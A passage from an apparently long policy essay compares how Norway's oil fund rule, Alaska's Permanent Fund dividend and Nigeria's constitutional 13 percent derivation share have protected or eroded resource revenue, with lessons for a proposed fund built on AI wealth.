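One common explanation, which Drago and Laine favour, is that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. They make overspending difficult to hide, and they have kept people in office who were involved when the rule began. The official who led the group that designed the rule in 2000 and 2001 later wrote a finance ministry working paper on it (Skjæveland, 2026). Stoltenberg was prime minister when the rule began and is now the minister who has to apply it. A new fund can't create institutions like these, but a country that already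 has them can use them. Strong institutions are also not sufficient, as Alberta's experience shows.

Agreement between the parties probably matters more. Blöchliger and Jin report that political acceptance of the rule is high. Labour introduced it, and the Conservative-led government of Erna Solberg made it stricter. The Progress Party campaigned against the rule for years but followed it after joining Solberg's government in 2013 and taking over the finance ministry.

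Humphreys and Sandbu argue that parties save more when they value what their rivals would buy, which suggests why such agreement might last. Norwegian parties disagree about taxes and oil drilling, but nearly all of them support a large welfare state. If Labour thinks that a krone spent by the Conservatives is worth 80 or 90 øre (hundredths of a krone) to its own voters, it loses little by leaving money in the fund. American parties are much further apart, so a fund created by one of them, such as the one in the Sanders bill, would start without this protection. Legislators can't write agreement between the parties into law, but they could improve a fund's chances of lasting by waiting for a design that both parties would vote for.

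The remaining explanation is that the fund grew faster than the demands on it. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2021* (2021) acknowledges that large increases in the fund's value allowed spending to rise significantly, and warns that lower petroleum income will eventually leave less room. In most years since 2001, a Norwegian finance minister could follow the rule and still offer voters more than the year before. Even cutting the limit from 4 to 3 percent was fairly easy, because spending was already at about 3 percent when the government did it.

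This explanation fits the evidence best, since it accounts for both the long record of compliance and the growing budget. The other two could also be right, because Venezuela and Chad spent their rising oil income, which shows that growth alone can't make a government save. But because of growth, Norway's institutions and political agreement have never had to withstand a long period of cuts.

A new fund could copy much of Norway's design. It could receive all the income before the government spends any, invest abroad, limit withdrawals to a cautious estimate of the real return and publish one percentage every year. Norway's timing is harder to reproduce. It adopted the limit when the fund paid for only 3 percent of public spending, so hardly anyone depended on the money, and the fund then received new deposits for more than two decades.

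Unlike Norway's fund, Sanders's would receive most of its shares at the beginning and could pay out 5 percent a year from then on. At that rate, its $7 trillion would provide about $1,030 a person each year, compared with $620 at Norway's 3 percent. Its managers also could not count on new oil money to make up for a bad year in the stock market. If AI shares fell by 30 percent soon after the first payments, Congress would have to choose between smaller payments and a shrinking fund, a choice Norway has so far avoided.

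## Whether paying every citizen protects a fund: Alaska

Norway saves its oil money without paying anyone a dividend. Alaska has paid one to nearly every resident each year since 1982, partly in the hope of protecting the state's savings. Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, expected voters to resist anyone who tried to raid a fund that paid them. *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) says supporters wanted residents to keep a vested interest in the fund. Both Sanders and Altman now cite Alaska as a precedent for AI.

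Hammond was partly right. No legislature has spent the fund's principal, but every year since 2016 the state has paid residents less than the amount set by the dividend formula. In 2025 it paid about a quarter of that amount.

### What the law protects

The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, and the law protects some of this money much better than the rest. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment puts at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and some related income into the fund's principal, which the state may use only for investments that produce income. A later law raised the share to 50 percent for leases issued after 1979, according to *Understanding the Fund* by the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state agency that invests the money. Spending the principal would require another constitutional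 amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters.

APFC's income from rent, interest and profitable investment sales goes into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority, according to APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. In June 2026 the reserve held $10.6 billion in uncommitted realised earnings, according to APFC's *Board of Trustees Ethics, Audit & Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026). That is about $14,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents.

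It is unclear exactly how much of the fund the legislature can spend. Deven Mitchell, APFC's chief executive, told trustees in May 2026 that the constitution protects the $59.2 billion deposited in the principal. He thought determining whether the legislature could spend all the rest, which includes gains on investments that APFC has not yet sold, would require legal analysis.

The dividend has the weakest protection, because it exists only in ordinary law.

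### How the formula works

The dividend formula has three steps, set out by Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the state supreme court's main ruling on the dividend. APFC adds up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and takes 21 percent of the total. Half of that amount goes to dividends. The state then divides the money equally among everyone eligible, which generally means anyone who lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous year, including children. If Y is the five-year income and N is the number of recipients,

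dividend = (0.5 × 0.21 × Y) / N

The dividend formula takes 21 percent of the fund's income over five years, which equals 105 percent of an average year's income, and allots half of that to residents. They should therefore get slightly more than half of what the fund earns in an average year.

For 2025, Y was $25.0 billion. Twenty-one percent of that is $5.25 billion, and half of that is $2.625 billion. The state expected a $1,000 dividend to cost $685.3 million, which implies about 685,300 recipients. Each would have received roughly $3,830 under the formula, instead of the $1,000 the state paid.

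The formula counts only realised income, so the dividend depends on when APFC sells assets. If APFC sells shares that have gained $1 billion, the dividend rises by about $150 a person in each of the next five years. If it keeps the shares, the dividend doesn't change, although the fund is just as rich.

### From long-time residents to everyone

The legislature's first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. A newcomer would have received $50, and someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050. Two recent arrivals, Ronald and Patricia Zobel, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that the plan violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The state paid everyone $1,000 that year instead.

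The ruling probably gave the dividend more defenders, because newcomers and parents of young children now had as much to lose as the longest-standing residents. In 1999, after a collapse in oil prices left the state with a budget deficit, politicians asked voters whether it could spend part of the fund's earnings on government after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83 percent said no. The vote was only advisory, but legislators left the dividend formula alone for another 17 years.

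High oil prices made that easier for much of the period, and the state could cover deficits from another savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve. By 2016 oil prices had crashed again and the state was using up its other savings.

### The 2016 cut

In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker, an independent, used the line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million, so each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,052. Three-quarters of legislators could have overridden the veto, but when they met in July they did not vote on it, which suggests that many were content to let Walker take the blame. According to The Washington Times (2017), Walker called the cut "by far" the hardest decision of his governorship but said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

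Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids dedicating state revenue to a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the governor and legislature to set spending priorities every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the fund and sent the fund's income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that the dividend statute was such a law, and that the money should therefore go to residents automatically and not be subject to a veto.

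The court disagreed, holding that the exception covers money going into the fund but not money coming out. The judges also searched committee records, the ballot summary and newspapers from 1976, and found no sign that legislators or voters had meant to allow permanent dedications of the fund's income. The dividend therefore needs an appropriation every year, which the governor can reduce. A critic quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* complained that the governor and the legislature could now ignore a mandatory law.

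The ruling changed less in practice than this suggests. The legislature had approved the dividend money separately every year since 1982, apparently because it worried about the same clause. So for more than three decades, Alaskans had received the full amount because politicians chose to pay it. *Wielechowski* made clear that no ordinary statute could guarantee it.

The dividend's supporters did punish Walker, who abandoned a struggling re-election campaign in October 2018. Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won after promising full dividends and repayment of what residents had lost. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including a large part of the state university's budget. People who relied on state services now fought back as hard as those who wanted a larger dividend. Opponents began a campaign to remove Dunleavy from office, and he restored some of the money. The dividend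 that year was $1,606, far less than he had promised.

### A limit on withdrawals

In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings for the general budget, which voters had rejected in 1999. To avoid taking too much, it adopted a percent-of-market-value draw, now 5 percent a year of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the draw $4.0 billion.

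Averaging makes the budget steadier, but the share of the fund actually withdrawn then varies. The fund had grown to $91.9 billion by the start of the year, so the $4.0 billion draw took only 4.3 percent of it. If markets had instead cut the fund to $55 billion, the same draw would have taken 7.3 percent.

The 2018 law left the old dividend formula in place, so Alaska has two conflicting rules for the same money. The annual draw that paid for the 2025 dividend was $3.8 billion. Under the formula, 69 percent of it would have gone to dividends, but the legislature used 18 percent for them and spent the rest on government.

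| Year | Paid per person | Old formula, approximately | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,052 | 50% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 | 47% |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $4,200 | 78% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,830 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,900 | 31% |

The 2026 payment includes $200 for energy costs, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The formula figure for that year comes from *The Friday column* (2026) by Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends and puts the total shortfall at about $1.8 billion.

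A published formula should help voters see when they have lost money, but officials stopped calculating the formula amount once the legislature began setting the dividend itself. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* calculated the 2017 figure from state data. One resident, Andrée McLeod, had asked state officials, lawmakers and reporters why nobody had made it public. Andy Josephson, a Democratic legislator, replied that people had talked about the number all the time. Both were partly right, because anyone with the data could calculate the figure, but most people don't have the data at hand when the payment arrives.

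### Dividends against schools

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. The fund now supplies more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue, so a larger dividend leaves less for almost everything else the government does. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025) reports that only the education department, at $1.4 billion, and the health department, at $1.1 billion, cost more than that year's dividend. Paying the full formula amount would have taken another $1.9 billion, more than the education budget.

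Legislators defended the $1,000 payment as what they could afford while raising school funding and limiting withdrawals from savings. According to Josephson, they had to make a deal over dividends in 2017 to avoid a government shutdown. Oil revenue can relieve the pressure for a while. When war raised oil prices in 2026, the state announced an extra $115 million for schools from its surplus (Smith 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

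Keithley considers a reduced dividend a tax and cites Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, who called it "the most regressive tax ever proposed". In 2026 a family of four received $10,800 less than the formula would have paid, which is 22 percent of income for a family earning $50,000 but about 2 percent for one earning $500,000. An income tax that raised the same money would take more from the higher-earning family and would also apply to people who live elsewhere and fly in to work in Alaska.

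Some people defend the cuts by pointing out that the federal government taxes dividends, so a little of every dollar the state pays out goes to Washington. Keithley replies that the cuts still cost Alaskans more than other ways of raising the money would. The loss of services matters too, since poorer families rely heavily on public schools and health care. A new tax could pay for both the dividend and the services, but the people who would pay most of it have a strong reason to prefer a smaller dividend.

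The payment is also least dependable for the people who need it most. Allyssa Canoy, a single mother of two in Fairbanks, told Bohrer that her family's $3,000 in 2025 would cover an unexpected $2,600 heating fuel bill. The formula would have given them nearly $11,500. Canoy said her family lived comfortably, but she wished politicians would find a better way to set the amount.

### Whether payments rise in election years

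Once politicians could choose the amount, they could pay more when they wanted votes. The first payments go out in early October, about a month before the general election. Brooks reports that since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. *Politicized?*, from the conservative news site Must Read Alaska, likens the larger payments to vote buying.

| Election year | Payment | Following year | Payment |
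|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | 2027 | not yet set |

The claim holds only from 2022. In each of the three earlier pairs of years, the election-year payment was smaller, and Walker made the original cut months before legislative elections. Since 2022, payments have averaged $2,062 in election years, compared with $1,142 in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

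Oil prices explain part of that difference. They were high in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and again in 2026, but very low in 2020. The extra payments for energy suggest that elections also matter. Bohrer counts three before 2026, in 2008, 2022 and 2024, all election years. Without the $200 for energy, the 2026 dividend would have been the same as in 2025. It seems likely that elections encourage legislators to be generous when they have money to spare, but the evidence is only three recent elections, and the largest payment coincided with an oil boom.

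Even in 2022 the legislature kept to its limit on withdrawals. The Senate voted for payments of about $5,500, including the full formula amount, but the House rejected them. The draw for that budget was $3.4 billion, in line with the rule.

### A rich fund that could run short

The legislature can draw only on the earnings reserve, so the state could run out of spendable money while the fund still held tens of billions of dollars. Realised income varies widely, from $2.5 billion in fiscal 2023 to $5.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to APFC's *Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026). In 2023 the state set aside $3.5 billion for the next draw and moved $4.2 billion from the reserve to the principal to offset inflation. The reserve's uncommitted realised earnings fell from $10.5 billion to $5.2 billion in one year.

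Strong markets have since refilled the reserve. At the end of July 2026 it had $5.7 billion of uncommitted earnings, after setting aside $4.1 billion for the following year's draw and $1.7 billion for inflation, according to APFC's *Committed to Alaskans*. If the fund then realised no income, the $5.7 billion would fall just short of covering the same commitments for another year. APFC could create more spendable income by selling investments that have risen in value, though it says it does not manage the fund for that purpose. After a crash, there would be fewer gains to realise. APFC's stress test estimates that the fund could lose around $35 billion in a severe financial crisis. The state would then have to divide whatever was left in the reserve between dividends and schools, with two-thirds of its general revenue at risk.

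The legislature has put off some of the transfers meant to protect the fund from inflation. A dollar now buys what 21 cents bought in 1980, and because the principal does not keep the income it earns, the law calls for a yearly transfer from the reserve to maintain its purchasing power. Between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2027, the legislature approved no transfer in seven of the twelve years and only part of the amount in an eighth. An extra $4 billion in 2020 reduced the shortfall to $4.6 billion. The legislature added another $4 billion to the principal in fiscal 2022, which would nearly close the gap if it counted as protection against inflation, but in May 2025 the trustees said the legislature could not relabel it that way, according to Business Wire.

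The 5 percent draw may be too high. APFC's advisers expect the fund to earn 4.8 percent a year after inflation, according to APFC's *Board of Trustees Regular Meeting* (2026). Such forecasts have been below 5 percent for years, while the real return has averaged 6 percent over 41 years, so the danger is not immediate. Senator Bert Stedman has proposed a 4.5 percent draw. At current values that would leave $400 million more in the fund each year, but the state would have to find savings equal to more than half the cost of the 2025 dividend. Ralph Samuels, a trustee, thought that high oil prices would make such a cut easier to pass. Legislators introduced 15 bills related to APFC in the 2026 session and passed none.

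The trustees want to merge the principal and the reserve into a single fund by constitutional amendment. The state could then withdraw up to a fixed percentage of the whole fund each year, and APFC's *49 Forward* (2025) says the constitution would protect the other 95 percent. The merger would keep the state from running out of spendable reserves while the principal was still large. It would also stop a future legislature from spending the reserve by a simple majority. Separate transfers for inflation would become unnecessary, although the fund would still lose real value if its returns after inflation were lower than the draw.

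The amendment would not guarantee the dividend, which the legislature would still set every year. Voters who mainly care about the payment would be hard to persuade, because the reserve could no longer fund larger dividends and they would get no fixed share in return. In 2021 Dunleavy proposed a constitutional requirement to split the draw equally between dividends and government, but the legislature did not pass it. In 2025 such a split would have paid about $2,770 a person. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat who won the governorship in November 2026, will inherit the dispute, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*.

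### What the dividend's defenders have defended

Alaska has made its residents several promises about the fund, and has kept some much better than others.

| Promise | Still in force? | Followed? | Full amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the principal invested | Yes, in the constitution | Yes | Yes, before inflation |
| Protect the principal from inflation | Yes, in statute | In full for 4 of 12 years | $4.6 billion short |
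| Limit the yearly draw | Yes, in statute | Yes, since it began | Yes |
| Pay dividends by formula | Yes, in statute | Not since 2015 | 31 percent in 2026 |

The low payments are not legal breaches, because the court has held that the legislature's yearly decision determines what the state owes. Residents have still received much less than the statute describes.

Supporters of Hammond's idea can point out that the principal survived several oil crashes, and that voters overwhelmingly rejected even a limited use of the earnings in 1999. They can also compare Alaska with Alberta, which founded its fund in the same year, paid no regular dividend and stopped its deposits in 1987. But Alaska's constitution required deposits six years before the state paid its first dividend, while Alberta's deposits were required only by ordinary law, so the constitution could explain the difference just as well.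 Norway has also kept to its spending limit without paying a dividend.

The constitution and the dividend may have protected the principal together. To spend it, politicians would need voters to approve a constitutional amendment, and voters who receive money from the fund have a reason to refuse. Politicians can cut the dividend without such a vote, and residents can only punish them at the next election, when they are also weighing issues such as schools and crime. This difference fits Humphreys and Sandbu's argument that savings last when someone other than the government can veto a withdrawal.

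The earnings reserve is a better test of whether recipients protect savings, because the constitution lets the legislature spend it. The legislature has respected the draw limit, but the dividend's defenders deserve little of the credit. They have often asked for payments that the limit would not allow without deep cuts to services or a new tax. Dunleavy's budget for 2025, for example, included a dividend of about $3,900. If the legislature had paid the formula amount that year, kept its other spending the same and taken the difference from the reserve, the draw would have risen from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent, well above the fund's expected return.

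Recipients also have not stopped the legislature from skipping the transfers from the reserve that protect the fund's principal against inflation. When the legislature skips a transfer, nobody's dividend falls, and the money stays in the reserve, available for future dividends. Most people may not know that a transfer was skipped. Mitchell wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of Alaskans understand very little about how the fund is structured, including which part the law protects from spending.

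## Whether a constitutional percentage protects producing regions: Nigeria

Alaska's legislature can underpay the dividend because only ordinary law sets the amount. Since 1999, Nigeria's constitution has guaranteed oil-producing states at least 13 percent of the revenue from natural resources on their territory. No government has lowered that percentage, but federal governments have reduced the revenue it applies to by excluding offshore oil and natural gas or by deducting other costs first.

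### From half to almost nothing

At independence in 1960, Nigeria's regions received half of the mining rents and royalties from their territory. The rule suited the politicians who made it. The north exported groundnuts, the west cocoa and the east palm oil, and the large ethnic group that dominated each region wanted to keep what its farmers earned. Oil exports had begun only two years earlier.

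Soldiers took power in 1966, and the east tried to secede as Biafra the next year. By the time the federal army won the war in 1970, oil was replacing farm exports as the main source of public money. Most of the oil came from the Niger Delta, home to the Ijaw, the Ogoni and other minorities. Military governments cut the derivation share to 45 percent in 1970 and to 20 percent in 1975, and kept all offshore revenue for the federal government. The derivation share was 2 percent or less for most of the 1980s, including under an elected government, and 3 percent from 1992.

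Jibrin Ibrahim, a political scientist quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025), blames 29 years of military rule for making the federal government the boss of the states. He adds that politics in a rentier state was about distributing the oil rent. The change also fits the condition that a government keeps paying only while stopping would leave it worse off. The promise became far more valuable after 1970, while the people it protected had few votes, no army and little influence over the generals.

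People in the producing regions gained some power to disrupt production in the 1990s. Protests drove Shell out of Ogoniland in 1993, and the military government hanged the Ogoni leader Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others in 1995. In December 1998 young Ijaw activists ordered the oil companies to leave their land. A constitutional conference had recommended a minimum of 13 percent, and the departing military government put it into the constitution that took effect on 29 May 1999.

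### How the money divides

Section 162 of the constitution requires the federal government to pay nearly all the revenue it collects into a common pool, the Federation Account. The 13 percent applies only to natural resource revenue "accruing to the Federation Account", not to money taken out beforehand.

In practice, several deductions come first, including the collection costs of government agencies and, until recently, large charges by the Nigerian National Petroleum Company (NNPC), the state oil company. The producing states then receive their 13 percent. The federal government takes 52.68 percent of the remainder, the 36 states 26.72 percent and local governments 20.60 percent.

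Suppose 1,000 units of oil revenue reach the account. The producing states receive 130. Of the remaining 870, the federal government gets about 458, the states 232 and local governments 179. Producing states also share in the 232. If ten of them split the 130 equally, each would get 13 units on top of the 6.5 that an average state receives, for a total three times that of a state without oil. The actual split is far less equal because it follows production.

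### The offshore case

In February 2001 the federal government sued all 36 states to establish the seaward boundaries of the coastal ones, which would determine how much oil counted as theirs. Akwa Ibom, whose oil is mostly offshore, complained that the government was withholding 40 percent of its 13 percent share, which would have left it with 7.8 percent of the revenue. The state put the total withheld at 15 billion naira, roughly $130 million at the time.

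In *Attorney-General of the Federation v. Attorney-General of Abia State and 35 Others* (2002), the Supreme Court of Nigeria sided with the federal government on the boundary, holding that a coastal state ends at the low-water mark and so earned nothing from oil beneath the sea. The court relied partly on colonial orders issued between 1913 and 1954 that named the sea as the regions' southern boundary. Egede (2005), in *Who owns the Nigerian offshore seabed*, objects that these orders never defined "the sea", and that Britain in the early 1950s regarded rights over the seabed as similar to rights over land. Egede had advised Lagos State, one of the losing parties, but also notes a difference between the constitutions that weakens the states' case. For revenue sharing, the 1960 constitution expressly counted the continental shelf as part of the adjoining region, while the 1999 constitution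 has no such clause. The old 50 percent rate, besides being higher, therefore applied to a wider area.

The states won most of the argument about deductions. The judges ruled that the government could not exclude natural gas from derivation, or charge foreign debt, NNPC's priority projects or joint ventures with oil companies to the Federation Account before sharing it. They granted an injunction against these practices.

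But the court refused to order any payment of arrears. The constitution sets 13 percent as the minimum for a formula that the National Assembly, Nigeria's federal parliament, has to pass, and the Assembly had not passed one. Justice Ogundare, who wrote the leading judgment, therefore called 13 percent a "magical figure" that gave no legal basis for calculating what a state was owed. States could demand accounts of the money from the federal government, but the court would order the government to produce them only if a state had first asked and been refused, and no state had shown that this had happened.

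President Olusegun Obasanjo then issued an order changing the formula inherited from the military. It initially gave the federal government the 7.5 percent that had gone to special funds, raising its share from 48.5 to 56 percent. All 36 states sued and lost. According to PaulPipar's summary of the 2003 judgment, *Attorney-General Of Abia State & Ors v. Attorney-General Of The Federation*, the president may modify an existing law to bring it into line with the constitution. The current percentages date from a further adjustment in 2004, so they come from a military decree and presidential changes to it.

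The coastal states did better in parliament. A 2004 act treats the seabed out to a water depth of 200 metres as part of the adjacent state, but only for derivation. Twenty-two inland states challenged the act because derivation payments leave less for the general division, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2005. The act restored a large part of what the coastal states had lost. It doesn't cover the deepwater fields that have opened since, such as Bonga, which lies under about 1,000 metres of water.

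States also fight each other over whose production counts. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Cross River no longer had a sea coast, because Nigeria had handed the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, and 76 oil wells went to neighbouring Akwa Ibom. More recently, the Revenue Mobilisation Allocation and Fiscal Commission, the federal body that monitors revenue sharing, moved 17 wells from Imo to Rivers after another Supreme Court judgment, according to the Federal Ministry of Information and National Orientation's *RMAFC Completes Review of Revenue Allocation Formula*. Better records of gas production have also allowed Enugu and Kogi to start receiving derivation. These disputes may hardly change the total paid to states, but a state can suddenly lose much of its income.

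### What the state oil company kept

The 2002 injunction did not end deductions. NNPC sold oil on the government's behalf and deducted its own costs and the cost of petrol subsidies before handing over the rest. In 2014 Lamido Sanusi, the central bank governor, told senators that as much as $20 billion was missing from the company's payments over 19 months. The president suspended him that month. A later audit by PwC accepted many of the costs NNPC claimed and found that it still owed at least $1.5 billion. In 2022 petrol subsidies used up NNPC's contributions to the Federation Account for months at a time. Motorists all over Nigeria benefited from the subsidies, and the delta states paid for part of them through smaller derivation payments.

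The federal government has acknowledged large debts to these states. In December 2022 the presidency announced that it had refunded 65 billion naira of the derivation owed on NNPC's past deductions, about 7 percent of the total, and still owed 861 billion. Iraq's government and the Kurdistan Region have a similar dispute over which national costs should be deducted before the region's share is calculated.

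By then the Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 had authorised further deductions. NNPC kept 30 percent of the government's profit oil and profit gas from production-sharing and similar contracts as a management fee. Another 30 percent went into a fund to explore for oil in new areas, many of them in the north. The table shows the division of 1,000 units of profit oil from a field where derivation is due.

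| Recipient | No charges | After both 30 percent charges |
|---|---|---|
| Federation Account, before sharing | 1,000 | 400 |
| Producing states | 130 | 52 |
| Federal government | 458 | 183 |
| All 36 states | 232 | 93 |
| Local governments | 179 | 72 |

The producing states still get 13 percent of what reaches the account, but this is only 5.2 percent of the original revenue. The federal government loses more units than the producing states do, but it controls NNPC, so unlike them it keeps some say over the money that doesn't reach the account.

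The effect on total derivation is smaller than it appears from the table. The two charges did not apply to royalties or taxes, and many production-sharing fields are in water deeper than the 200-metre limit.

President Bola Tinubu ended both charges in February 2026. The presidency's statement, *President Tinubu Signs Executive Order for Direct Remittance of Oil and Gas* (State House, 2026), calls the management fee unjustified because NNPC already keeps 20 percent of its profits for working capital and investment. It estimates that all the deductions together diverted more than two-thirds of what the Federation Account could have received. This seems high for all oil revenue, since the two largest charges together took 60 percent of only one kind of income. Companies with production-sharing contracts must now pay royalties, taxes and the government's profit oil directly into the account.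 Penalties for burning off gas also go there instead of into a gas infrastructure fund.

Mohammed Shehu, who chairs the revenue commission, welcomed the order and said the commission had long asked for such reforms, according to Quick News Africa's *RMAFC hails Tinubu for oil revenue remittance order* (2026). The federal government had a strong reason to agree with the delta this time, because it receives 458 of every extra 1,000 units in the account, more than three times what the producing states get in derivation.

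In *NNPCL battles liquidity pressure under Tinubu's direct revenue remittance order*, Olaoluwa reports that all three levels of government have received record payments since the change, while NNPC has run short of cash and stopped sending staff abroad for training. The war in the Middle East also raised oil prices in 2026, so the record payments aren't due to the order alone. The legal directory Chambers questions whether an executive order can amend an act of parliament. If a court decides that it can't, or a later president withdraws the order, the deductions could resume because the 2021 act still authorises them. Tinubu has promised a full review of the act.

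### The Excess Crude Account

Nigeria also tried to save oil money before sharing it. The government based each year's budget on a cautious oil price, and from 2004 it put any extra income from higher prices into the Excess Crude Account for use in a bad year.

The economic reasoning resembled Chile's, but the legal basis was very weak. Under the constitution, revenue in the Federation Account belongs to all three levels of government and must be distributed among them, with no provision for a savings account. In the 2002 case, Cross River had already complained about "Excess Proceeds Accounts" that held back oil income above the budget price. State governors later sued over the Excess Crude Account. They had a good legal argument. They also had an obvious political motive, since governors can serve at most two four-year terms and their successors might spend whatever they saved.

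So the federal government kept the account going by negotiation, and governors regularly negotiated payouts. The balance reached about $20 billion in late 2008. The account was meant to be drawn on when oil prices crashed, and spending some of it then softened the crisis. But by the middle of 2010 less than $4 billion remained. The government rebuilt it to $11.5 billion by the end of 2012, then let it fall to about $2.5 billion by January 2014, while oil was still selling for more than $100 a barrel. Little was left when prices collapsed later that year. In 2023 the account held less than half a million dollars.

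The federal government also withdrew money from the account between 2004 and 2019 without first paying the producing states their 13 percent derivation share. By December 2022 it had refunded 477 billion naira of the 764 billion it owed them for this. Parliament created a separate sovereign wealth fund by law in 2011, with $1 billion. That fund has lasted better, although governors objected to it too.

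### Who got the money

Derivation goes to state governments, and governors control most of it. Many residents learned of the refunds only in November 2022, after Nyesom Wike, then governor of Rivers, said at the opening of a new building that the money had paid for his projects. People in other delta states then asked their own governors what had happened to their states' refunds.

Some of the money was certainly stolen. James Ibori, governor of Delta State from 1999 to 2007, pleaded guilty in London in 2012 to laundering tens of millions of dollars and was sentenced to 13 years in prison. Diepreye Alamieyeseigha of Bayelsa State pleaded guilty to corruption charges in Nigeria in 2007, and a president from the same state later pardoned him. For *Chop Fine* (2007), Human Rights Watch used interviews and budget documents to investigate local governments in Rivers State. The state's 2006 budget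 was $1.3 billion, about $250 per resident, and the researchers found collapsing schools and clinics without basic supplies. A study of one state can't establish how typical this was.

Official surveys of every state give a mixed picture. Based on consumption, Nigeria's statistics bureau classed 23 percent of people in Bayelsa as poor in 2018–19, compared with 40 percent nationally. In 2021–22 it surveyed more than 56,000 households about living conditions such as clean water, schooling and health care. On that measure, 88.5 percent of people in Bayelsa were poor, compared with 63 percent nationally, and only one state had a higher rate. Delta State had less poverty than the national average in both surveys.

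Bayelsa's result suggests that oil can raise private incomes while public services stay very bad, even in a state with unusually high revenue for its population. The state's creeks and swamps also make roads and pipes expensive to build. The surveys can't show how Bayelsa would have fared without the 13 percent share. Studies of revenue windfalls in other countries offer better comparisons.

People near the wells also suffer harms that people in their state capital do not. In a 2019 study, Anna Bruederle and Roland Hodler compared siblings conceived before and after a nearby oil spill, because families near pipelines may be poorer to begin with. They found that a spill before conception raised deaths in the first month of life by about 38 per 1,000 births. The constitution gives these villages no claim of their own on the derivation money, but the 2021 petroleum act requires oil companies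 to pay 3 percent of their yearly operating costs into trusts for host communities. Delta's leaders had wanted more, and resented the 30 percent for exploration elsewhere.

The 13 percent did not bring peace either. In November 1999, six months after the constitution took effect, soldiers destroyed the town of Odi in Bayelsa after a gang killed policemen there. Human Rights Watch found that politicians in Rivers armed gangs to help them win the 2003 election, and control of the state's growing revenue made winning more valuable. The economist Aderoju Oyefusi surveyed 1,337 people in 18 delta communities and found that more than a third were willing to take up arms. A person's education, income and property predicted this willingness better than their level of grievance did. If that is right, revenue sharing would reduce violence only where governors spent the money on schools and jobs.

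By 2009 militants had shut down a large part of Nigeria's oil production. The government offered an amnesty and paid each registered fighter 65,000 naira a month, then about $430. Around 26,000 people enrolled in the first years, attacks fell sharply and production recovered. In 2016 a new government planned to cut the programme's budget by about 70 percent. A group called the Niger Delta Avengers blew up pipelines that year, and the government restored the funding. The group had other grievances, including the prosecution of a former militant leader. Still, the fighters, who could stop production, got their money back within about a year, while the states were waiting for arrears dating from 1999.

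### Why the percentage is still 13

The derivation clause is still in force, but its legal protection is weaker than it looks. Amending it takes two-thirds of each house of the National Assembly and 24 of the 36 state assemblies. Nigeria long had nine recognised oil-producing states, which left 27 that would gain from a cut, more than the 24 needed. Now that Anambra, Enugu and Kogi also count as producers, all 24 remaining states would have to agree. This makes a cut harder to pass, but the change is recent, and the clause had already survived for two decades without it. Fear of renewed unrest and presidential candidates' need for votes in the delta probably protected it more.

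The same politics has kept the share from rising, though the constitution sets 13 percent only as a minimum. At a national conference in 2005, delegates from the delta demanded 25 percent immediately and 50 percent later. Other delegates offered 17 percent, the delta delegates walked out, and the share stayed at 13 percent. A conference in 2014 also failed to agree on an increase.

Governments have only partly followed the clause. They have paid 13 percent for most of the period, but repeatedly on less revenue than the law required. The Supreme Court ruled against several of these practices in 2002, and the presidency later admitted to others. The producing states have clearly not received everything due to them. In 2022 the government acknowledged nearly 1.7 trillion naira in arrears for NNPC's deductions and the Excess Crude Account, of which it had paid about a third.

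Lowering the 13 percent would be an open attack on the delta, and newspapers would report it widely. Deducting money for a new exploration fund or petrol subsidies before the percentage is applied has the same effect on a state's income but is harder to explain. A promised fixed share of AI tax revenue could be reduced in the same way unless the law also specified which taxes counted, which costs could be deducted first and who would check the calculation.

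Nigeria's revenue commission has had little success changing the rest of the formula. It produced a report in April 2022, then dropped it because constitutional amendments in 2023 gave the states new responsibilities for electricity, railways and prisons. It began again in August 2025. The economist Uche Uwaleke suggested tying any extra money for states to infrastructure, and Ibrahim said nobody was comfortable giving governors more without such conditions, because of "the terrible level of accountability" in state governments.

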